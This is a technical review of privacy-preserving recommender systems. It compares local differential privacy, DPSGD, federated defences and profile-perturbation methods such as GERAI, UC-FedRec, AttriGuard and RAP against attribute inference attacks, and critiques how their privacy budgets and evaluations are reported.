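*A Local Differential Privacy based Hybrid Recommendation Model* (Neera, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the text of reviews as well as noisy ratings. The user's device turns each review into numbers, and the server combines a prediction from these numbers with one from the ratings. On two sets of Amazon reviews, this lowered the error at every privacy budget ε from 0.1 to 3. However, the device adds no noise to the review numbers, so the extra accuracy comes from data that ε does not cover.

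### How far results vary

*Differential privacy in collaborative filtering recommender systems* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2023) reviews 26 papers on methods that add noise to the users' data, to the updates during training or to the finished model. The reported effects on accuracy range from a substantial loss to a possible improvement over a system without protection, which the review attributes to a 2017 method by Yang and colleagues that multiplies the matrix by a random one. The review does not put these results on a common scale, and the papers differ too much in their data, measures and definitions of privacy for an average to be meaningful.

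Most of the 26 papers try to reduce the loss of accuracy in one of three ways. Some reduce the noise needed, for example by limiting how large an embedding can become. Some add noise to only part of the data, such as ratings that count as sensitive. Others add data from another service or from the public. Reducing the loss in these ways can weaken the protection. One method adds noise only to the non-zero parts of each update, which reduces the amount of data to send but gives up the differential privacy guarantee.

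Film data appear in 19 of the 26 papers and health data in only one. The reviewers would like more tests on sensitive subjects such as health, finance and jobs. The accuracy results may not hold for these subjects, since the accuracy lost to noise depends on the number of users and how many items each has chosen.

In January 2024, Müllner and colleagues measured the effect of noise on three newer recommenders, two neural networks and one graph-based model, using film, music and grocery data. At ε = 0.1, more than 99.99% of users received at least one different recommendation in their top ten. The average Jaccard distance between the lists with and without noise was between 0.81 and 0.97, which for two lists of ten corresponds to about three shared items at best and fewer than one at worst. Accuracy also fell substantially, most of all at small values of ε. The study randomised only a sample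 of the unchosen items, so full randomised response would probably have done more damage.

### Local noise against noise during training

The broadest comparison so far is the study that Parsarad and Wagner published in November 2025. They tested four recommenders:

- **SVD** is ordinary matrix factorisation.
- **BPR** (Bayesian personalised ranking) also uses embeddings, but its training aims to rank items the user chose above others.
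- **NCF** (neural collaborative filtering) combines the embeddings with a neural network.
- **VAE** (variational autoencoder) compresses a user's whole profile into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct it.

The researchers used MovieLens-1M and Yelp reviews of businesses in Arizona. They removed ratings below three stars, as well as users and items with fewer than five ratings. This left 6,038 users and 3,258 films in the MovieLens data, with 138 ratings per user, and 9,872 users and 7,156 businesses in the Yelp data, with only 18 ratings per user.

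They compared local noise with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD), which requires a trusted server that holds the true data. At each training step, the server calculates how each example would change the model and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then averages the changes and adds random noise before updating the model. This can take much longer. On Yelp, one pass through the data with BPR took three minutes with ordinary training and almost seven hours with DPSGD.

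The paper states these approximate NDCG@10 values:

| Recommender | Data | Noise | ε | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | MovieLens | DPSGD | 1 to 10 | 0.6 |
| NCF | MovieLens | Not specified | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| NCF | Yelp | Not specified | 1 | Above 0.4 |
| BPR | MovieLens and Yelp | DPSGD | 1 to 10 | 0.4 |

NCF with DPSGD lost the least accuracy, less than 10% at ε of about 1. SVD and BPR lost more. VAE did badly on Yelp even without noise, which Parsarad and Wagner attribute mainly to the sparse data. Accuracy fell sharply at small privacy budgets with DPSGD, but changed much less between the smallest and largest budgets with local noise.

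Local noise gave higher NDCG@10 than DPSGD for SVD on MovieLens and Yelp, BPR on Yelp, and VAE on MovieLens. Parsarad and Wagner still recommend DPSGD for services that prioritize accuracy, provided ε is at least 1, but found that its advantage disappears at very small privacy budgets.

Neither result shows which method gives better recommendations for the same protection, because ε is not necessarily comparable between the two. With DPSGD, ε limits only what the finished model reveals about a single interaction. The study also includes no attribute inference attack, so it provides no other way to compare the two methods' protection.

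### Which items did the local noise add?

The privacy budget has surprisingly little effect on accuracy under local noise, given how many false entries randomised response creates. The reason may be how the program applies the noise, which the paper describes inconsistently. The formula removes chosen items and adds unchosen ones, but the text implies that the program only removes chosen ones. The program may also follow the 2024 study by Müllner and colleagues, from which the rule comes, and test one unchosen item for each chosen one.

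The three readings lead to very different data. The table applies them to the average profile at ε = 1.

| Items that the program randomises | MovieLens, true and false entries | Yelp, true and false entries |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 101 true, 839 false | 13 true, 1,920 false |
| Chosen items and an equal number of others | 101 true, 37 false | 13 true, 5 false |
| Chosen items only | 101 true, 0 false | 13 true, 0 false |

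If the program randomised all items, an average Yelp profile would contain about 150 false entries for every true one. The paper describes no correction for them, so the recommenders would have had very little to learn from, yet SVD and BPR did better on Yelp with local noise than with DPSGD. The flat curves also fit the other two readings better. If the program only removes items, it keeps 52% of the true entries at ε = 0.1 and adds no false ones, so a recommender on dense data might lose little accuracy.

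This is an inference from the results, and the code Parsarad and Wagner published should settle it. If one of the two milder readings is correct, the curves show the accuracy lost to noise that does not provide the guarantee, and providing it could reduce accuracy far more.

### Users with niche tastes and the pull of popular items

Parsarad and Wagner call an item popular if it is among the top 20% by number of ratings. They call a user niche if fewer than half of the items in the user's profile are popular, blockbuster if more than 85% are, and diverse otherwise.

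Niche users received the least accurate recommendations from every recommender on both data sets. With NCF and DPSGD, their NDCG@10 was about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp, while diverse users reached about 0.7 in the best case. With VAE, niche users' score was close to zero. According to the paper's discussion, blockbuster users received the most accurate recommendations, but the highest score it quotes is for diverse users.

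It is harder to say how much of this gap comes from the noise. Niche users' scores soon stopped rising as the privacy budget grew. Almost all of the improvement from a larger budget came from popular items, and accuracy on unpopular items was low at every budget. This suggests that the recommenders served niche tastes poorly to begin with, and that a service cannot fix the problem just by adding less noise. Even so, the researchers report that with SVD and BPR, niche users had especially large losses from noise.

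Popularity lift measures whether noise pushes users towards popular items. It is the average popularity of the recommended items minus that of the items in the user's profile, divided by the profile's average. If 4% of users have rated the average film in someone's profile, and 14% have rated the average film recommended to them, the lift is (14 − 4) / 4 = 2.5. Niche users had lifts above 2.5 with NCF and SVD when DPSGD added little noise.

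Strong DPSGD noise made the lift negative, meaning that the recommenders recommended less popular items than users had chosen. Parsarad and Wagner explain that this apparent gain in fairness is a side effect of lower accuracy, because the noisy model no longer distinguishes popular items from unpopular ones. Local noise left the lift close to its original positive level.

The 2024 study found the opposite for local noise. The popularity of recommended items rose sharply as ε fell, and the bias grew most for users who prefer unpopular items. Both studies used MovieLens-1M and the same formula, but they tested different recommenders and filtered the data differently. They may also have randomised different items. Random false entries obscure a user's particular tastes, so the recommender suggests popular items instead. Random removals don't change the relative popularity of items. A service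 therefore has to measure the effect on its own system.

### Choosing a budget from such curves

To choose a privacy budget, a service can plot accuracy against ε for its own recommender, using about as many users as it has. A curve from 6,000 users may greatly overstate the loss of accuracy for a service with millions, especially if the server corrects the counts.

The plot needs an upper reference line showing the accuracy without noise and a lower one showing the accuracy of recommending the same popular items to everyone. Where the curve meets the lower line, the noise has removed all the accuracy gained from personalisation. Niche users and any smaller groups need separate curves. The service can then set the largest loss it will accept for any group and choose the smallest ε that keeps every group within that limit. With a limit of 10%, DPLCF would fail at ε = 1 even on the large film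 data set, where it lost 14% on average.

Parsarad and Wagner describe privacy budgets between 1 and 10 as a reasonable compromise. But if accuracy is about the same at 0.1 as at 10, the larger budget weakens privacy for little or no benefit. Such a small difference is also a reason to check whether the program adds as much noise as its formula requires.

Under local differential privacy, the service also lacks the true profiles it needs to draw the curve. Parsarad and Wagner could tune their recommenders on held-out ratings from public data. A service would need volunteers to share their real histories, and people who volunteer may differ from those who want protection.

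The curves are also based on one report per user, and repeated reports would need either more noise or a larger total privacy budget. Parsarad and Wagner, Gao et al. and Neera et al. did not run attribute inference attacks, so their results cannot show whether lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 per item would protect a user's gender well enough to justify the lost accuracy.

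## Testing whether local noise stops attribute inference

Three systems published between 2021 and 2024 were tested against attribute inference, a test that most accuracy studies lack. They add noise to the personal details users provide, to the training objective or to the model updates that devices upload. None randomises the list of films a user has watched, so their results cannot show how well full randomised response would protect a profile.

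### GERAI: noise on stated facts and on training

In *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) designed GERAI for services that ask users for their gender, age and occupation. Its recommender is a graph convolutional network, which computes a user's embedding from these attributes and the embeddings of the films the user rated. Using the attributes improves the recommendations but also makes them reveal more about the user. Zhang, Huang and colleagues assume the service can be trusted and aim to protect users from outsiders who see their films and recommendations.

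The first stage randomises the stated facts, along with statistics such as the user's number of ratings and average rating. The paper lists 21 such features. GERAI picks a few at random, sets the rest to zero and divides the privacy budget among those it picked. At the default ε of 20, it picks eight and gives each a budget of 2.5. It replaces a number with a random one that is probably close to it. For a category such as gender, it flags the true value with probability 50% and each other value with probability 1/(e^2.5 + 1), or 7.6%. GERAI often leaves gender out, so an attacker who saw only these flags would reach a balanced accuracy of about 58%.

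This stage does nothing about the films, which also reveal gender. The second stage therefore adds noise to the training objective. For each film a user chose, training picks one the user did not choose and tries to give the chosen film the higher score. If x is the difference between the two scores, the error is −log σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. GERAI replaces this with the approximation

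log 2 − x/2 + x²/8.

The difference x is a weighted sum of d numbers that the network computes for the two films. Written out in terms of the weights, the approximate error is a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the users' data. GERAI adds Laplace noise to each coefficient, with a scale of

(d + d²/4) / (ε × number of training examples).

With d = 60, ε = 0.4 and 80,000 training examples, the scale is 0.03.

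This ε covers one training example. An average user contributes about 85 examples, so the total ε for that user's films is 34. The proof also treats the d numbers as fixed, but training keeps adjusting the network that computes them from the true data. The guarantee may therefore not cover everything the finished model reveals.

### GERAI's results

The experiment used the 943 users of MovieLens-100K. The attacker was a small neural network that received each user's real films and the recommended ones. It trained on 80% of the users and guessed the attributes of the other 189.

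The paper reports F1 scores, which normally combine precision and recall, but does not specify which version of F1 it uses. Nearly all its scores for simpler attackers match a whole number of correct answers out of 189, so they are probably plain accuracy. The table shows the results with ten recommendations per user.

| Recommender | F1, gender | F1, age group | F1, occupation | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
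| Graph network, no defence | 0.836 | 0.725 | 0.277 | 0.296 |
| BPR, no defence | 0.773 | 0.694 | 0.277 | 0.280 |
| BlurMe | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.267 | 0.148 |
| DPAE | 0.771 | 0.688 | 0.260 | 0.153 |
| DPNE | 0.772 | 0.685 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| DPMF | 0.770 | 0.703 | 0.262 | 0.154 |
| RAP | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.262 | 0.264 |
| GERAI | 0.755 | 0.663 | 0.261 | 0.270 |

DPAE, DPNE and DPMF are earlier recommenders with differentially private training. RAP trains a recommender against a simulated attacker. BlurMe's low NDCG@10 may partly be due to how the researchers ran it.

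GERAI gave the best recommendations of all the defended systems, with an NDCG@10 about 9% below the undefended graph network's. Its privacy advantage is small. The attacker's score on gender was only 0.015 lower against GERAI than against DPMF, a difference of about three of the 189 test users. About 71% of the users are men, so always answering "male" would score 0.71, and the attacker still scored 0.045 higher than that against GERAI.

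GERAI compares less favourably with BPR, which learns only from the films and never receives the stated facts. BPR gave slightly better recommendations, and the attacker's score for gender was only 0.018 higher against BPR than against GERAI. Much of GERAI's improvement over the graph network therefore comes from limiting a leak that the service created by feeding gender into the model. A service could avoid that leak by not asking for gender.

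Removing one stage at a time shows what each contributes. With five recommendations, the score for gender was 0.851 without any defence, 0.791 with noise only on the objective, 0.788 with noise only on the features and 0.760 with both. NDCG@5 fell from 0.247 to about 0.22 in all three cases with noise, so using both stages reduced accuracy little more than using one.

Zhang and colleagues also varied both budgets. Reducing the budget for the objective, which they tested between 0.1 and 3.2, generally weakened the attack and worsened the recommendations. For the features, they tested budgets of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20. At 0.5 the recommender no longer captured users' preferences. The attack sometimes did about as well at 10 as at 20, which the rule for dividing the budget helps to explain. Between 5 and 20, each selected feature gets 2.5, so a larger budget adds features without reducing the noise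 on any of them.

### The attacker already had the films

GERAI changes the recommendations but leaves the user's real films in the attacker's input. An attacker could ignore the recommendations and classify users by their films alone, and GERAI would have no effect on the result. The paper does not report how well this attack works. If it scores above 0.755, GERAI's result shows only that its recommendations worsened this particular neural network's predictions.

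Tests with other classifiers also provide little evidence about protection. A naive Bayes attacker scored 0.429 for gender against both GERAI and the undefended graph network, which is worse than a coin toss. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier also did worse than always answering "male", even without a defence. Only a fourth method, a Gaussian process, was strong enough for a useful comparison. Its score fell from 0.810 without a defence to 0.656 against GERAI.

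### Attacking recommenders trained on users' devices

Federated learning keeps profiles on users' devices. The server sends out a shared model, each device trains it on the user's data and uploads the changed model, and the server averages the uploads. Each device's changes to the model still depend on the user's profile.

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Yuan and Yin, 2022) tested how much these changes reveal to a curious server. The server subtracts the model it sent from the one it received, then trains a neural network to predict an attribute from the difference, using data from users who have disclosed that attribute. With labels for 10% of the users in a training round, the attack scored an F1 of 0.677 for gender and 0.528 for age group on MovieLens-100K, and 0.684 and 0.522 on MovieLens-1M.

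These scores are clearly better than random guessing, which is the paper's comparison. But the paper also calls them "accuracy", and if they are plain accuracy, always answering "male" would beat the attack on gender in both data sets. The attacker also learned from very few labelled people, about 47 in the smaller data set and 60 in the larger one, while a real service might have thousands. Each round used half of the users in the smaller data set and a tenth of those in the larger one, and the attacker had labels for 10% of them.

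The researchers then attacked the parts of the model separately. The user component, which processes the stated facts and the films, leaked the most. In the neural network that computes the final score, the first layer leaked more than the last.

Their defence, the adaptive privacy-preserving mechanism, gives leaky parts more noise. It limits every parameter to between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε. The paper gives two different allocations, one in the formula and another in the description of the experiments:

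| Part of the model | ε in the formula | ε in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| User component | 30 | 30 |
| Item component | 40 | 60 |
| First layer of the scoring network | 50 | 40 |
| Second layer of the scoring network | 60 | 50 |

Both allocations give the user component the most noise. Adaptive noise protected users about as well as the heavier uniform noise (ε = 30), while keeping nearly all the accuracy of the lighter uniform noise (ε = 60). On MovieLens-100K, the hit rate in the top 20 was 0.103 with adaptive noise, 0.067 with ε = 30 and 0.105 with ε = 60. On MovieLens-1M, the scores were 0.053, 0.043 and 0.054.

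Against the neural network, adaptive noise lowered the score for gender from 0.677 to 0.559 on MovieLens-100K and from 0.684 to 0.574 on MovieLens-1M. On MovieLens-100K, however, a nearest-neighbour attacker still scored 0.613, compared with 0.677 without noise. The score of an attacker who switched to this simpler method would therefore fall only about half as much as the main result suggests. FedNews, an earlier method that adds the same amount of Laplace noise to every parameter, gave slightly better protection on this data set, where the best of the four attackers scored 0.608. On MovieLens-1M, adaptive noise protected better, with a score of 0.574 against 0.614 for FedNews.

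More labels also helped the attacker. When the labelled share rose from 10% to 30% on MovieLens-100K, the neural network's score against adaptive noise rose from 0.429 to 0.498 for age and from 0.559 to 0.585 for gender.

The same kind of noise also protected some recommenders much better than others. On MovieLens-1M, uniform noise lowered the score for gender from 0.728 to 0.601 in a federated version of LightGCN, a graph-based model, but only from 0.676 to 0.675 in a federated version of NCF.

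### UC-FedRec: letting users choose

*A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) lists the 2022 study alongside UC-FedRec, which Hu and Song (2024) present in *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack*. UC-FedRec distributes the loss in accuracy differently, by letting each user decide which attributes to keep private.

Users who do not mind their gender being used, for example, help train a filter, a classifier that predicts gender from an embedding. Their devices keep the gender labels and upload only noisy updates to the filter. The devices of users who want to hide their gender then adjust the recommender so that the filter assigns each gender about the same probability. A setting called β controls how much weight this training gives to privacy.

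The researchers tested it on MovieLens-1M and on data from the Chinese review site Douban, where the private attribute was location. Each attribute was private for a random 30% of users. On MovieLens with a graph-based recommender, the attacker's AUC for gender fell from 0.817 to 0.631, and NDCG@10 fell from 0.544 to 0.509. Stopping training early gave the same NDCG@10 but left the AUC at 0.787, so a weaker recommender explains only part of the fall in AUC with the filters. These NDCG@10 values come from ranking one film among 50 others, not among the whole catalogue.

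For users who wanted to hide everything, Hu and Song also compared the filters with LDP noise on the uploads (ε between 0.1 and 0.7) and Gaussian noise on the finished embeddings. At its strongest setting, UC-FedRec reduced the AUC for gender to 0.5 and kept 84% of the original NDCG@10 and 89% of the hit rate. They report that LDP noise kept only about 72% of the original performance and Gaussian noise only about 50%.

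Most of the cost falls on those who ask for protection:

| Attributes the user keeps private | Hit rate in the top ten | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.542 |
| One | 0.830 | 0.526 |
| Two | 0.781 | 0.495 |
| Three | 0.773 | 0.479 |

Users who have no attributes they want to hide can still get slightly less accurate recommendations, because everyone shares one model. With β at 0.7, their hit rate on Douban fell from 0.724 to 0.698. By contrast, GERAI and the 2022 method add noise for everyone, including people who would rather have better recommendations.

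UC-FedRec also depends on some users sharing their attributes. With 30% of attributes private, the system could hold the AUC at 0.56 with a hit rate of 0.75. When all attributes were private, the same level of protection lowered the hit rate to 0.63, because nobody had trained the filters and only random noise remained. The filters also create a risk, because the server holds a copy of each one. It could use a filter that predicts gender from embeddings to infer the gender of anyone who has not asked for protection.

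Choosing a single attribute gives incomplete control. The filter for age alone lowered the AUC for gender from 0.817 to 0.753, while the filter for gender lowered it to 0.651. Users can also ask for protection after training, and the server then adjusts their embeddings. This lowered the attacker's score for age from 0.387 to 0.291, but the adjustment cannot undo what the server learned from earlier versions of the embeddings.

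### Measured attacks and the theoretical limit

When ε covers everything the system uses about a person, the limit on balanced accuracy, e^ε / (1 + e^ε), also applies to AUC. So if an attack reaches an AUC of A, the privacy budget for the whole person must be at least ln(A / (1 − A)). The next table compares the limits with the measured scores for gender. GERAI's scores are for ten recommendations, and the federated scores are for MovieLens-100K in the 2022 study and MovieLens-1M in UC-FedRec.

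| System | Stated ε | What ε covers | Score before and after | Limit if ε covered the whole person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GERAI | 20 and 0.4 | Stated features; one training example | F1 0.836 → 0.755 | Above 99.9999% for ε = 20 |
| Adaptive noise | 30 to 60 | One model parameter | F1 0.677 → 0.559 | Above 99.9999% |
| UC-FedRec | 1 | Uploads | AUC 0.817 → 0.631 | 0.731 |

In the first two systems, the privacy guarantee is far too weak to explain the lower scores. The 2022 method's guarantee is even weaker than its ε suggests, because the budgets of all the parameters add up. One matrix in the user component has 64 × 64 = 4,096 parameters, so with ε = 30 for each parameter, the matrix's total budget is 122,880 for a single upload.

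UC-FedRec's experiment shows that its budget of 1 does not cover a person's total privacy loss. According to the paper's general settings, devices add this noise even without the filters. Without them, the attack reached an AUC of 0.817. A total budget of 1 per person would have limited the AUC to 0.731, so the actual total must have been at least 1.5. The formal total is higher still, because devices uploaded updates in many training rounds.

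Attacks usually fall well short of the theoretical limit. In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025), an attack on US census survey data reconstructed people's sex correctly 65% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing from the general distribution alone and a theoretical limit of 84%. The attack came closer to the limit as ε grew, and without privacy protection it recovered every record.

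The gap exists partly because the limit assumes a worst-case attacker. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) explains that this attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every record except one. Real attackers have neither advantage, so noise with a large ε can still stop them. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites US Census Bureau experiments that found such protection, but warns that calling it differential privacy may suggest a guarantee that a large ε does not provide.

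### Weak attackers and uninformative attributes

A low score can also mean that the researchers chose a poor attacker. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* that the choice of attacker can make a large difference. They inferred gender from the noisy updates of a model that predicts income. The updates are too long for a classifier to use directly, so the attacker must first shorten them. One attacker kept the largest of every few neighbouring numbers, and another used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the updates vary most.

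| ε per training step | How the attacker shortens the updates | AUC | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.9 | Largest of neighbouring numbers | 0.30 | 57% |
| 96.9 | Principal component analysis | 0.98 | 94% |
| 6.46 | Principal component analysis | 0.70 | 70% |

Tested against only the first attacker, ε = 96.9 would have looked safe. Stopping the second attacker took 15 times as much noise. The recommender studies used similar privacy budgets and only a few attackers, so their low attack scores may also be due to weak attackers.

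Sometimes the data contain little information about the attribute. Jayawardana and colleagues attacked LDP reports in 2026 and found that accuracy for weakly correlated attributes barely changed with the amount of noise. Occupation in the GERAI test looks like such a case, with a score of only 0.277 without a defence and 0.261 with GERAI. The 2022 study left occupation out because the earlier attack could not infer it well.

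Noise can also do the opposite, ruining the recommendations while leaving the attribute exposed. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested noise on finished embeddings as a baseline for their own defence. On MovieLens-1M with NCF, it lowered NDCG@10 from 0.054 to 0.007, but the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender fell only from 74.9% to 73.4%. Across all models, data sets and attributes, this noise reduced NDCG by an average of 59%. The attack may have lost less accuracy than the recommendations because a classifier can combine evidence from the whole embedding, whereas a ranking depends on small differences between films.

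A privacy audit gets closer to the worst case by making the attacker's task as easy as possible. Li and colleagues constructed a record whose update changes as much as possible when one attribute changes. They then gave the attacker all the record's other attributes and repeated the attack thousands of times. The attacker's error rates give a lower limit on ε. For example, if the attacker wrongly reports a change 10% of the time and misses a real one 10% of the time, ε must be at least ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. In their tests, the theoretical ε was 16 to 26 times the measured one for a single attribute. They argue that this justifies larger privacy budgets against attribute inference. However, they measured only one training step, and a recommender that trains for hundreds of rounds would need an audit of all the rounds together.

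## Comparing defences on equal terms

Each test of noise used its own attacker, data and privacy budget, so their scores cannot be used to determine which defence protects users with the least loss of accuracy. Even a comparison within one study can mislead if one defence runs at a stronger setting than another. Stronger settings usually protect users better and damage recommendations more, so a defence can look very private or very accurate only because of the setting its designers picked.

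### A procedure

A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Fix what the attacker sees (profiles, embeddings or recommendations) and which labelled users the attacker learns from.
2. Run each defence at several settings, from very weak to very strong.
3. At each setting, measure the attacker's success and the quality of the recommendations.
4. Plot one curve per defence, with the loss in recommendation quality on one axis and the attacker's success on the other.
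5. Choose a level of attacker success and read off what each defence loses at that level.

The 2012 results for BlurMe illustrate the last step. The attacker's accuracy was about the same after adding 1% dummy films chosen greedily (58%) as after adding 10% chosen at random (61%). Random selection needs roughly ten times as many dummy films for that level of protection.

Two curves can also cross, so that one defence loses less accuracy at mild protection and the other at strong protection. Comparing just one setting of each defence would not show this.

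### Dummy items against local noise

Jia and Gong followed most of this procedure in 2018, when they compared AttriGuard with four older defences on their Google Play data. Their experiment directly compares profile perturbation with local differential privacy. The private attribute was again the user's city, one of 25, and the default attacker was a neural network trained on unaltered profiles.

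| Defence | What it does to a profile | Needs the true city | Needs other users' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | Makes the smallest change that misleads its own classifier | No | Yes |
| BlurMe | Adds apps that count as evidence against the user's city | Yes | Yes |
| ChiSquare | Changes apps with a strong statistical link to other cities | Yes | Yes |
| Quantisation (QPM) | Moves the profile to one of 200 typical profiles | No | Yes |
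| LDP-SH | Randomises every entry | No | No |

ChiSquare is named after the chi-square statistic. For each app and city, this measures how far the number of users in that city who rated the app departs from the number expected if app and city were unrelated. QPM ("quantization probabilistic mapping") approximates the game-theoretic defence, which is too large to compute. It sorts similar users into 200 groups and solves the problem only for the groups' average profiles.

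LDP-SH applies local differential privacy to each entry separately. An entry has six possible values, the five star ratings and "not rated". The "SH" stands for "succinct histogram", because the method was designed to estimate how common each answer is in a large group. Jia and Gong left out Google's RAPPOR because it might report several different ratings by one user for the same app.

In the first test, Jia and Gong ran each defence at a range of settings and plotted the attacker's accuracy against the average number of entries changed. AttriGuard needed substantially fewer changes than any other defence to reduce the attacker's accuracy to the same level. QPM's curve was short because replacing a profile with an average one changes many entries at any setting.

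The second test compared recommendation precision at equal attacker success. Jia and Gong set each defence so that the attacker was right about 10% of the time, the base rate for this data set. They hid five of each user's rated apps and had a matrix factorisation recommender suggest a list of apps to every user. Precision is the share of suggested apps that are among the hidden five. If a defence lowers precision from 0.05 to 0.04, the relative loss is 20%. AttriGuard had a smaller relative loss than the other four defences.

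The paper plots both results as curves without listing the values, and it gives no ε for LDP-SH. It therefore shows that AttriGuard did best, but not how much less accuracy a user would lose by choosing it.

### Why local noise needed more changes

Jia and Gong attribute the result to a difference in aims. A defence against attribute inference only has to stop the attacker's guess from depending on the true attribute, whereas LDP has to hide every difference between two profiles. Two people in the same city may have rated entirely different apps, and LDP must hide those differences even though they reveal nothing about where the two people live.

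The toy classifier illustrates how many changes each defence makes to a profile. The invented man who watched the war film, the action film and the comedy has a score of 2.1, and adding the romance lowers it to 1.2 with a single change. Suppose the catalogue also has 95 films that men and women watch equally often, each with a weight of 0. Randomised response flips all 100 entries with the same probability q, so the man's average score becomes 2.1 − 3.6q. Lowering it to 1.2 requires a q of 0.25, which means 25 changes on average. Nearly 24 of these are to films with a weight of 0, so they don't affect the score.

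The catalogue in the Google Play test was a hundred times larger, and AttriGuard reduced the neural network's accuracy to the base rate with about four changes per user. The next table shows how many of the 10,000 entries would change under ordinary randomised response with six possible values. LDP-SH differs in detail, but it also has to randomise every entry.

| ε per entry | Chance that an entry changes | Expected changes per profile |
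|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% | 6,478 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 326 |
| 9.4 | 0.04% | 4 |

With only four changes, randomised response would usually add four random apps and leave all of the user's real ratings in place. This would hardly affect an attacker's inference, whereas AttriGuard picks the four entries that most affect its classifier's prediction.

The extra noise also makes other attributes, such as age or political views, harder to infer, without requiring a list of what to protect. The test did not measure this benefit because it covered only protection of the user's city. The result is therefore less relevant to someone who wants to hide many attributes or does not know in advance which ones an attacker will look for.

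### How far the 2018 result reaches

The defences used different information. BlurMe and ChiSquare received each user's true city, but AttriGuard did better without it. LDP-SH used the least information, since it had neither the true city nor data from other users.

Jia and Gong altered data only for the 10% of users in the test group but averaged precision over all users, which makes the losses look smaller. If the test group lost half of its precision and the other users lost none, the overall loss would be only about 5%. The recommender also learned mostly from unaltered data. If all users adopted a defence, the app embeddings would deteriorate too, and the ranking of the defences might change.

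LDP may have been at a particular disadvantage. A server can recover part of the lost accuracy by correcting for the noise, as DPLCF does with its counts, but the paper describes no such correction, so it compares AttriGuard with uncorrected local noise. A correction might not have helped much with only 16,238 users, but it could help a large service more.

ChiSquare changed more entries than BlurMe but lost less precision, so ranking the defences by number of changes also puts these two in the wrong order. The second test therefore deserves more weight than the first.

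The second test also has a small flaw. Its formula for the loss uses the absolute difference between the two precision values, so an improvement would count as a loss. This matters little when noise clearly lowers precision, but dummy items have slightly improved some accuracy scores in other experiments.

Finally, the defences gave equal protection against only one attacker. If they had been matched against the random forest instead, which was harder to mislead, each defence would have needed a different setting.

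### Testing recommenders trained on different data

Each defence produces a different training set, which makes it surprisingly hard to give the resulting recommenders the same test. If researchers alter the profiles before they set test ratings aside, dummy items end up in the test and can make a defence look better than it is, as may have happened with BlurMe. Slokom and colleagues designed a protocol for their PerBlur study that avoids this:

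1. Split each original profile at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Apply each defence to the training part only, so that all recommenders face the same real choices in the test.
3. For each user, list the items that appear neither in the original profile nor in any of the altered versions, and draw 1,000 of them at random.
4. Add one test item at a time to these 1,000 and check how highly each recommender ranks it.

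For example, a MovieLens user with 100 films has 80 for training and 20 for testing. With 5% additions, BlurMe adds four dummy films to the 80, and PerBlur adds four that may be different. The 1,000 films that compete with the test films must then come from outside the original 100 and both sets of dummies. Otherwise one recommender would treat a film as already watched while the other could still recommend it, and the test films would face different competition.

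Under this protocol, anyone who wants to add another defence later has to draw new competitors and run every test again. PerBlur, for example, removes films that suit the user from the pool, which leaves weaker competitors and may raise all the scores. Slokom and colleagues ran two batches of tests, one for PerBlur with removal and one for PerBlur without it. On the Last.fm data, the recommender trained on unaltered profiles had an NDCG@10 of 0.078 in one batch and 0.088 in the other. This 13% gap is about three times the 4% that PerBlur without removal lost on the same data, so only scores from the same batch are directly comparable.

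Drawing 1,000 competitors also adds some chance variation, so Slokom and colleagues repeated the draw five times and averaged the results. Feng and colleagues ranked the test item against every item the user had not chosen, because scores from a random sample can be unstable and inconsistent with scores from the full catalogue. A comparison could combine the two ideas by ranking each test item against the entire shared pool.

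### RAP and the dispute over its baseline

Adversarial training takes a different route from altering profiles, because the recommender itself learns to withstand an attack. Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning*, built a system called RAP in this way. A simulated attacker receives the embeddings of a user and of the films the user has rated or seen recommended, and learns to predict gender, age group and occupation. The recommender then adjusts its own parameters to minimise

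recommendation error − α × attacker's error,

where α sets how much protection counts. The attacker trains again on the new recommendations, and the two alternate until neither improves much. The service needs the true ratings and attributes for this, so RAP protects users only from outsiders.

RAP also shows why a comparison needs several settings. Beigi and colleagues tested RAP with α at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Recommendations became less accurate as α rose, but the attacker's score fell only until 0.5 and then rose. The main results use α = 1, which was therefore worse than 0.5 on both measures.

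The researchers compared RAP with BlurMe and LDP-SH on the 943 users of MovieLens-100K. For each test user, they removed 35, 40 or 45 rated films from the profile and added the same number of recommended ones. A neural network trained on unaltered profiles then inferred the user's attributes from the combined list. The table gives the results for gender, with precision measured on lists of 35 recommendations.

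| System | Attacker's AUC, 35 films | Precision, 35 films | Attacker's AUC, 45 films | Precision, 45 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP without its attacker | 0.766 | 0.156 | 0.766 | 0.145 |
| LDP-SH | 0.659 | 0.071 | 0.640 | 0.055 |
| BlurMe | 0.627 | 0.118 | 0.588 | 0.099 |
| RAP | 0.604 | 0.152 | 0.528 | 0.142 |

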